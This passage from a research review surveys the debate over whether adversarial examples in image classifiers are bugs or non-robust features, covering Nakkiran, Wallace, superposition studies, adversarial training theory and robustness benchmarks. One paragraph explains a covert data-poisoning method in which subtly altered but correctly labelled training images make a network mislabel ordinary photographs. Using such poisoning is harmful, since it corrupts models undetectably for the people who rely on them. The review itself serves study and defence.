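| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, combined size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, combined size 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran writes that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". Nakkiran's attack fools its target almost every time but almost never fools another network, even one of the same design trained on the same images. A classifier trained on the attack's images learns the visible rule but nothing that helps it classify ordinary photographs. These adversarial examples are bugs, and they are easy to find if one looks for them.

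The second term of the sum keeps out features of the target class, but it also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the true class. The altered picture of a dog may therefore contain extra non-robust features of dogs, which would help explain why retraining gives scores well below the 10% expected from guessing. This does not affect the main result, that a small change can fool a network without adding anything that other networks use as evidence for the wrong class.

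Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, which is compatible with bugs causing some of it too. They also took the result as support for their explanation of transfer.

One part of their answer fits Nakkiran's numbers less well. They argue that non-robust features cannot be a minor by-product of the attack, because a classifier trained on their shifted-label set follows those features more often than the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with a combined size limit, the margin was only 33.2% to 27.3%. With a limit on each value, the classifier followed the visible features more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Nakkiran used a smaller network, larger changes and fewer attack steps, any of which could explain the difference. The true-label scores are far above guessing in every replication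 with an ordinary attack, so the useful features are present, but whether a classifier prefers them to visible ones seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

Nakkiran also built a dataset called adversarial squares to show that a classifier can become vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple rule based on whether the image is brighter or darker than mid-grey withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel.

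Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. No rule based on brightness could match more than about 90% of the labels, so the network must have memorised the mislabelled squares by their pixel noise. Its output has to change steeply to give one white square a different label from the nearly identical squares around it, and an attacker can exploit that steepness. Removing either the wrong labels or the pixel noise eliminates the effect. A network that Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data was also robust.

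The original team accepted this example too. They noted that a standard network stays robust on the squares as long as there is no label noise or overfitting, which supports their view that the data help determine whether a classifier becomes vulnerable. The squares cannot show how common bugs are among attacks on photographs, which Crawford and colleagues addressed in 2026.

Nakkiran pointed out a security risk that follows from the original results. In the shifted-label set, each picture carries non-robust features of the next class and has that class's label. If someone altered the pictures in the same way but kept the correct labels, a network would learn to connect the features of each class with the label of the class before it. By symmetry, the 43.7% accuracy in the original experiment implies that the network would give these wrong labels to ordinary photographs 43.7% of the time,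 labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer. A person checking the training set would see nothing wrong, since every picture would look normal and have the right label.

### Learning from wrong labels without an attack

A network can also learn from wrong labels when nobody has altered the pictures. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace ran this partly trained network on all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its wrong answers. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images and wrong labels reached 49.7% on the ordinary test images, higher than the 43.7% from the shifted-label set.

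In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might receive the label "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels, classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures using the average brightness and variance of the digit images.

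Wallace explains the results of Ilyas and colleagues as distillation, in which one model learns from another model's answers and picks up some of what that model has learned. A trained network produced the wrong labels in these experiments, so the labels contain information about that network. On this view, the small changes to the pictures are not what makes learning possible.

The best support for this view is a toy example. Wallace placed 32 points at random on a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to reproduce all 32 labels. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, labelled 23 of the original points correctly, compared with an average of 16 from guessing. Since the labels were random, there were no useful features to learn, and the second network instead recovered the boundary the first had learned.

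Engstrom and colleagues answered that such recovery is much harder for large networks. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs can be reconstructed from about $d+1$ labelled points, but a deep network is so flexible that its outputs on a whole training set need not determine its behaviour on other inputs. They cite earlier researchers who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise images. Their own experiments also worked when the second network had a different design, so copied parameters are also an unlikely explanation.

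They agree that something passes from the first model to the second, and argue that it is the features. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this picture with that label also learns to associate green with frogs, so it does better than chance on real frogs. This kind of distillation works only if the first model's features are useful. They add that ordinary training could also be described as distillation from the people who labelled the images.

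Nakkiran's pictures provide the strongest evidence for this reply. Their labels also match the first model's answers almost every time, yet a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So agreement with a trained model is not enough; the pictures must also contain features that predict the labels. Wallace's experiments do show that success with wrongly labelled data is not, by itself, evidence that the features are fragile or invisible, since a feature such as a green background is neither. The conclusion that the features are fragile or invisible depends on the limit on the size of the changes, and on visible features in the shifted-label set leading to wrong answers.

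### A special case of superficial correlation?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the paper's finding was not new. According to Engstrom and colleagues' summary, the pair saw non-robust features as a special case of models relying on superficial correlations, a view already common among researchers who study how models perform when conditions change. These correlations hold in the training data and in test data from the same source, but may fail elsewhere.

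Their main example used photographs that researchers had filtered, without any attack, to leave only the high-frequency content, meaning the finest variations in brightness from one pixel to the next. To a person, the filtered pictures look like plain grey rectangles. Models trained and tested on them still chose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about half the time. Wallace's objection doesn't apply to this evidence, because no earlier model helped make the pictures or the labels. The result shows that photographs contain plenty of predictive information that people cannot see, but not that a classifier given the whole picture would use it.

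Gilmer and Hendrycks also argued that small pixel changes are too narrow a test of robustness. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to fine detail but can make it more sensitive to broad changes. In one of their examples, it lowered accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that adversarially trained models are not robust in general and depend on other superficial patterns.

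Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study many more kinds of change, and said that other useful but incomprehensible features would only strengthen their thesis. They disputed that the field had already understood the point. They said most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, which is the World 1 view.

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, tested the idea on software that repaints one picture in the style of another by matching a classifier's features. The results looked much better to Nakano with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with a standard one, as one would expect if the standard network's features mean little to people. But this did not explain why VGG, an older network design, works well without adversarial training. The original team could offer only a partial answer, that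 VGG's early layers are unusually robust.

### What the original team did not claim

Rohin Shah, who was not part of the exchange, was more confident in the theory than the people who proposed it. In *Are adversarial examples caused by real but imperceptible features?* (2019), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah accepted the hypothesis. He expected bugs to become less important in networks trained on large and varied data, but expected adversarial examples to persist because models and people use different features.

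Engstrom and colleagues listed two claims they had not intended to make. The first was that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Overfitting and the high dimensionality of images can also produce them, and the revised paper cites Nakkiran's examples in a footnote. The team maintains only that fixing bugs will not be enough, because models also need to learn "the right features". The second was that adversarial examples result only from the dataset; a network's design can matter too.

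## Do all adversarial examples come from predictive features?

Not all adversarial examples come from predictive features. In 2019, Nakkiran designed an attack specifically to produce adversarial examples that carry no useful feature of the wrong class, so it did not show how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs. Researchers have since measured this. They have also asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except ordinary classification, and whether crowding inside a network could explain the same attacks without non-robust features.

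### How often ordinary attacks exploit bugs

Crawford and colleagues looked at how an attack affected classifiers other than its target to find out whether it had altered a feature that predicts labels. Networks of the same design usually reach very similar decision boundaries even when they start from different random parameters, presumably because they learn the same predictive features. They should not share quirks that come from one network's particular parameters.

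For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point, and averaged the four sets of output probabilities. If $\tilde f(x)$ is this average for an image $x$, and $x'$ is the altered copy, the score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class the attacked model now chooses. Suppose an attack makes that model label a dog "cat". A score near 1 means the other four classifiers' output has changed about as much as it would if a real cat had replaced the dog. A score near 0 means their output has hardly changed, so the attack exploited a bug in the attacked model.

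The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an attack counts as a likely bug if its score is below 0.10.

| Limit per value | Images still classified correctly | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So weak attacks often exploit bugs, and strong ones almost always alter features that other networks use too. At 3/255, both are common.

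The last row doesn't mean that the bugs are gone, because a change of 3/255 is already enough to fool the classifier on 96% of images, often through a bug. With a larger limit, the attack can keep lowering its loss after the label has changed, and it then alters shared features as well. The percentages therefore describe what an attack of a given size does, which may be more than it needs to change the label. The cut-off of 0.10 is also a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and altered features probably lie on a spectrum.

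A second test didn't depend on other networks. The attacked classifier had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which should have taught it features that survive such changes. An attack that works through those features should survive the changes too. After random transformations, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label, while 86% of the examples made not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method, returned to the original image's label. Both sets had a perturbation limit of 16/255, at which ordinary attacks alter features almost exclusively, so the test compares the two extremes and provides little evidence about the mixed cases at smaller limits.

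Bugs and non-robust features also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly. With this method, the share of likely bugs at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3/255, compared with about 13/255 in an adversarially trained model. This difference would be hard to explain if bugs and non-robust features were the same weakness.

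### Do robustified images still contain non-robust features?

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with robustified images, the new classifier kept only 2.0% accuracy under attacks that could change each value by up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. This does not clearly contradict the original result, because the attacks were of very different sizes. Ilyas and colleagues limited the combined size of the change instead of the change to each value. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the combined size is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the larger limit used in 2019.

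| Experiment | Limit | Largest combined size | Standard training, robustified images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Combined size | 0.25 | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Combined size | 0.5 | 21.9% | 70.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 3/255 per value | 0.65 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 8/255 per value | 1.74 | 2.0% | 61.6% |

The two kinds of limit cannot be converted exactly into each other. Every change allowed at 3/255 per value has a combined size of at most 0.65, but an attack with a combined limit of 0.65 could also put most of its change into a few pixels, which makes it stronger. The results are still consistent, because in 2019 too the protection shrank quickly as attacks grew.

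Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different doubt, that the attack used in 2019 was too weak. They tested classifiers trained on robustified images with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is more reliable than projected gradient descent alone. With a combined limit of 0.5, the classifier kept only 3.7% accuracy in the conference version of the paper but 18.9% in the preprint, close to the 21.9% of 2019. The preprint also reports that randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 19.5%. The results therefore depend heavily on training details, and the preprint's 18.9% gives little reason to think that a weak attack produced the 2019 result.

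Classifiers trained on robustified images are still less robust than adversarially trained ones. Crawford and colleagues found that only about 10% of successful attacks on such a classifier at 8/255 were likely bugs, even though robustifying the data would do nothing to remove bugs. Most of the attacks altered features that other networks trained on the same robustified images also used. They then robustified the images a second time, using the new classifier in place of the adversarially trained one. The resulting images mostly looked like their starting images, as happens with a classifier that relies on non-robust features. They conclude that the robustified images still contained non-robust features and that standard training had found them again.

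An experiment by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggests how this can happen. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, they asked whether non-robust features respond to statistical accidents of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or to small parts of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In the second case, a picture that keeps the dog's shape may well keep the texture too, and nothing in standard training stops a classifier from using the texture.

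To test this, they trained a classifier on attacked images in which visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, much as in the shifted-label set. They then tested it on robustified images, where only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features it had learned were separate accidents, they would not help on these images, and whatever it had learned from visible content would push its score below chance. But when the robustified images came from adversarially trained models, it scored above chance, with 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet and 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10.

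Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so that result is only slightly better than chance. The ImageNet result looks stronger, but guessing would give 11% only if the nine classes were equally common. They may not be, because many of Restricted ImageNet's original classes are dogs. The experiment is decent evidence that some non-robust features are parts of visible patterns, but it doesn't show that most of them are.

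Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary networks have more in common with slightly robust ones than with each other. A standard classifier correctly labeled 58.3% of test images whose features came from another standard model, and 79.9% when the features came from a slightly robust model, one adversarially trained against very small changes. Targeted attacks made with a slightly robust model also transferred much better. Transfer therefore seems to depend most on moderately fragile features, which different networks tend to share.

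### In what sense might they not be "real" features?

Ilyas and colleagues judged usefulness only by supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues' second argument, which their title refers to, is that a feature is truly useful only if a network can also learn from it by other methods. They tried three that do not need labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, masked-image learning trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion learning trains it to remove added noise.

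They took robust and non-robust features from supervised classifiers, built a training set from each kind, and trained networks on both sets with all four methods. To measure what a network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal outputs and tested it on ordinary images. The table, from the proceedings version, gives this accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary training images. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

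| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked-image | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

With supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the non-robust features did slightly better than the robust ones. With the other methods they did much worse, and on Tiny-ImageNet they were nearly useless. Their CIFAR-10 scores were still above zero. In another of the paper's tests, a contrastive network trained on ordinary images reached 78.5% accuracy, and 0.433 of that would be about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

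The comparison also favours robust features for a reason that has little to do with how well they predict labels. The changes to each picture in the non-robust set had a combined size of at most 0.5, so a picture labelled "frog" might still plainly show a truck. A network that learns to fill in missing patches of this picture has to represent the truck, but preserving a faint pattern typical of frogs barely helps it fill in the patches. The robust set had no such limit, so its pictures could change until they looked like their labels. Part of the difference may therefore come from how large and visible the features are.

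But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happens in reverse. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from random noise instead of photographs. Contrastive learning on these features reached 60.0% accuracy, while supervised learning reached only 18.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The non-robust features a network learns seem to depend heavily on the task it trains on.

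The paper compares such features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a classifier will associate it with a label. The comparison is apt in that both are shortcuts that help in a particular kind of training. But non-robust features predict the labels of untouched test images, which a planted pattern does not, so they are real features by the 2019 definition. They are "not real" only in that they are much less useful for learning about images in general, and Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed otherwise.

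### Too many features in too little space

A different explanation starts with how networks store what they have learned. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, often describe a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each feature, with each direction scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature here is something the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel, and it need not be fragile or hard to see. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. When a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition, some of the directions have to overlap.

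Overlap causes interference. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length one, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The second term is usually small, because most features are absent from any one image, and a network can learn to ignore weak readings. An attacker can get round this by changing many features slightly. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1, and that the network ignores any reading below 0.15. An ordinary image with one of the 50 at full strength gives a reading of 0.1, which has no effect. An attacker who raises all 50 by only 0.05 adds $50 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.25$, enough to register as a cat. The whole change has size about 0.35, much less than one feature at full strength.

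Elhage and colleagues proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, after finding that small model networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. The main objection was that this result is only a correlation. A network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to alter, and under the feature account, that alone would make it more vulnerable. Another objection concerned the measure of superposition, which was the sum of the squared weights divided by the width of the layer. In many networks, rescaling the weights changes this measure without changing the network's answers. The scale did matter in these small models, however, because they used the same weights to store features and to read them back.

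Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. This was a further objection, because if squeezing information into narrow layers causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should be less robust. But it isn't clear that superposition predicts this, since two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features might have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape.

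Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran three experiments to test whether superposition causes vulnerability or is only correlated with it. The first two used a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely present, such a model fits more of them into the same units, which increases superposition. They trained 30 models with features that ranged from always present to present 10% of the time, and attacked each with changes about a tenth of the usual input size. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This supports the claim that superposition causes vulnerability, although changing how often features occur also changes the data.

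In the second experiment, they kept the data the same and used adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. Here the causation runs the other way, from robustness to superposition. The third experiment was similar but used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions in a long list. Its reconstruction errors were smaller for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability in ResNet18.

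The autoencoder evidence also depends on what one measures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses, based on how evenly activity is spread across them. With adversarial training, this number fell by up to 60% in small networks trained to distinguish ten classes, but it as much as doubled in tasks with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. If both measures are roughly right, networks do not always become robust by reducing superposition. But both measures are indirect, and an autoencoder may split one feature into several or miss some features.

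### What happens when superposition is removed

The clearest experiments on what causes adversarial examples are in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026). They use an invented task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the class with the largest total is correct. The correct label can therefore be recalculated after any change to the input, without asking what a person would see. The networks had to pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

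The researchers derived the change that would best exploit the overlaps, and ordinary attacks found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This still changes the network's width, so a further test better addresses the objection about the number of features. They kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

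The same paper suggests that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were independent of one another, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Real images gave weaker support. In image classifiers with a very narrow layer before the final decision, the overlaps between classes predicted much of an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the networks' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the overlaps shrank. Something other than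 crowding in the final layer must have kept them vulnerable, possibly superposition in earlier layers. The survey concludes that controlled examples link superposition to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common this link is in deep networks and whether vulnerability ever requires superposition.

### Can these explanations all be true?

The feature and superposition accounts are mostly compatible. The feature account describes which patterns in the data predict labels, while the superposition account describes how a network stores what it learns. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to the older ones, and claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

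Either cause can produce adversarial examples without the other. In the earlier worked example, the classifier added up two features without any crowding, and an attacker could still reverse its answer almost every time by changing feature B. In the invented task of Stevinson and colleagues, the data allow a classifier that no tested attack could fool, and the classifier becomes vulnerable only when the layer is too narrow.

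The accounts do conflict if either is meant to explain all adversarial examples, as Gorton and Lewis think superposition might. The shifted-label experiment is a difficulty for their view. A reading disturbed by interference closely resembles the contaminated features that Goh described, and the experiment would have failed if the attacks had altered only such features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test whether this would be enough for the experiment to succeed. It could be enough if the interfering features also help predict the target class, but then the attack is adding predictive features.

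Superposition also complicates the measure that Crawford and colleagues used. They count an attack as altering predictive features if it changes the answers of other networks trained on the same data. But networks that arrange their features the same way also share their interference, so an attack could transfer without adding anything that predicts the new label. The study's figures are thus better evidence of how many attacks exploit quirks of a single network than of how many work through predictive features. Separating shared interference from predictive features would require training a new classifier on the attacks that transfer and testing it on ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

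## Why does training favour these features, and can different training prevent it?

Standard training favours non-robust features because its loss depends only on how well the classifier predicts labels on unaltered images, and these features often predict those labels very well. Adversarial training changes what the loss measures and has produced classifiers that are much harder to fool. But even the best of them fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

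### What the loss leaves out

The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider makes the point in one line. For the weighted vote among features described earlier, it is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]$$

The last expectation is the correlation that defines a useful feature, and nothing else about $f$ appears in the formula. Increasing a feature's weight lowers the loss at a rate equal to that correlation. Training therefore treats two features with the same correlation alike, even if an attacker can easily reverse one and cannot affect the other.

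Real losses also depend on how features overlap, and they change little once the classifier's answers are confident and correct. But they are still averages over unaltered images, so they never include a feature's value at $x+\delta$. More images from the same source would not change this, because the fragile feature predicts labels in those images too.

### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, and the inputs for each label form a Gaussian cloud, with most points near the centre and fewer further out. The clouds have centres $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. Training looks for the centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that make the observed points most probable, and the classifier then assigns each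 new point to the cloud more likely to have produced it. This gives the rule

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

If the inputs vary independently, the weight on each input is its class mean divided by its variance. So an input that varies little within each class gets a large weight, even when its two class means are close together.

The rule uses the Mahalanobis distance of a point from the centre, $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$, which measures each step against the data's usual spread in that direction. A step of 0.1 counts as one unit where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only as a tenth of a unit where it is 1. The attacker's limit uses ordinary distance, which ignores this spread, so the attacker can choose a direction in which a small step covers a large Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability in this model to this mismatch.

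An invented example with two inputs shows the effect. The class means are plus and minus $(1,\ 0.2)$, and the variances are 1 and 0.01 (standard deviations 1 and 0.1). Used alone, the first input gives the right label 84% of the time and the second 98% of the time. The best rule for combining them has weights $1/1 = 1$ and $0.2/0.01 = 20$. The score at the centre of the positive class is $1 + 20\times0.2 = 5$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 400\times0.01}\approx 2.24$, so the accuracy is about 98.7%.

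The shortest shift that brings this score to zero has length $5/\sqrt{1^2+20^2}\approx 0.25$. It moves the second input from 0.2 to about −0.05 and hardly changes the first.

Suppose we add 0.5 to both variances when we compute the weights, as if the data were noisier than they are. The first variance rises from 1 to 1.5, but the second rises from 0.01 to 0.51, about fifty times its true value. The weights become 0.67 and 0.39.

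| | True variances | 0.5 added to both |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 20 | 0.67 and 0.39 |
| Accuracy, unaltered | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Shift that flips a typical point | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy under the worst shift of 0.25 | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the worst shift of 0.5 | 1% | 70% |

The new rule is nearly four times as hard to fool, but its ordinary accuracy is almost 12 points lower. It gets little from the second input and does only slightly better than the first input would alone. The example illustrates only the direction in which adversarial training moves the classifier, because the added 0.5 is arbitrary and the resulting covariance is not the one in the theorem.

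### The three theorems

The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues measures the damage an attacker can do to the standard solution. The attacker may change a point by any amount but pays a penalty for the size of the change, at a rate set by a constant $C$. Up to a constant factor, the loss increases by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

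Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. $C$ must be large enough that the attacker does not gain from making unlimited changes. For independent inputs with variances $\sigma_i$, the formula is a sum of terms $\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-1$, each of which becomes large when its variance is small. With variances 1 and 0.01 and $C=200$, the first input contributes about 0.01 and the second contributes 3. If the same total variance were split equally, the total damage would be about 0.04. The theorem proves that an equal split is always the best case, because the data's measure of distance is then proportional to the attacker's.

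The formula doesn't contain the class means. The loss here measures how badly a point fits the cloud for its own label, so an attacker can increase it in a narrow direction even if the two classes do not differ there. But the attacker can change the label only if the classifier also uses that direction to separate the classes, as it does in the example. The theorem therefore supports the argument's claim about geometry better than its claim about predictive features.

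The second theorem describes what adversarial training learns in this model. It finds the same centres as standard training, but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

The number $\lambda$ falls as the permitted change grows. With no attacker, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula returns $\Sigma_*$. A stronger attacker gives the identity matrix more weight, so the learned measure of distance blends the data's with the attacker's. As in the example, the smallest variances rise by the largest proportion, and the classifier relies less on those inputs. The theorem applies to attacks below some size. Its proof limits the average size of the changes instead of the size of each one, but the two limits become equivalent as the number of inputs grows.

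According to the third theorem, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest is closer to the line between the two class centres after robust training than after standard training, in the worst case over possible class means. In the example, the angle between this direction and the line is about 76 degrees after standard training and 19 degrees after robust training. An attack on the robust classifier therefore moves a point roughly towards the other class, while an attack on the standard one moves it almost sideways. This fits an earlier observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust image classifiers tend to look more meaningful to people.

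### What adversarial training adds

A labelled photograph in the training data identifies one list of pixel values as a frog. Adversarial training also treats every image within the permitted distance as a frog. This extra information is about which changes people ignore, and developers supply it when they choose the set $\Delta$, because the photographs don't contain it. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a prior, meaning an assumption that training combines with the data. The robustified images carried some of the same information because an adversarially trained model was used to make them.

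The information that adversarial training gives a classifier about which changes to ignore doesn't cover fog or rotation, and it is sometimes false. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within the usual limit of 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 picture so much that it no longer fits its label. In preliminary tests, the attacks used during training did this too, so adversarial training sometimes teaches a classifier to ignore a change that matters.

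Adversarial training also takes much more computation than standard training. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 attacks every training image in ten steps, and each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a standard one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Attacks with fewer steps take less, but the training can fail suddenly, leaving a classifier that resists the weak attack it trained on and almost nothing stronger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method failed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that takes several times as much computation.

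### How robust have classifiers become?

The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defences under AutoAttack and records each defence's lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table gives selected results for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each input value by at most 8/255.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
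| Adversarial training, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (top entry) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Standard and robust networks combined, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 points between the 2018 and 2021 entries, but by only seven in the next three years. The entry from Bartoldson and colleagues still leads the list, whose newest entries date from 2024, although at least one result published elsewhere is about a point higher. The problem is much harder with 100 classes instead of ten, and the best entry on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% ordinary accuracy.

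All these figures are upper bounds, because a better attack can only lower them. One defence on the CIFAR-10 list kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when evaluators added attacks made on a related model. Four others, all presented in 2019 or 2020, keep less than 2% accuracy. RobustBench therefore runs its standard test and also invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence.

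### Would more scale be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy is low simply because the networks and datasets are too small. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with formulas such as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss, which here combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, though $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains however much computation developers use.

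The formulas suggested that the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation for training. A larger run on 300 million distinct synthetic images produced the 73.71% result.

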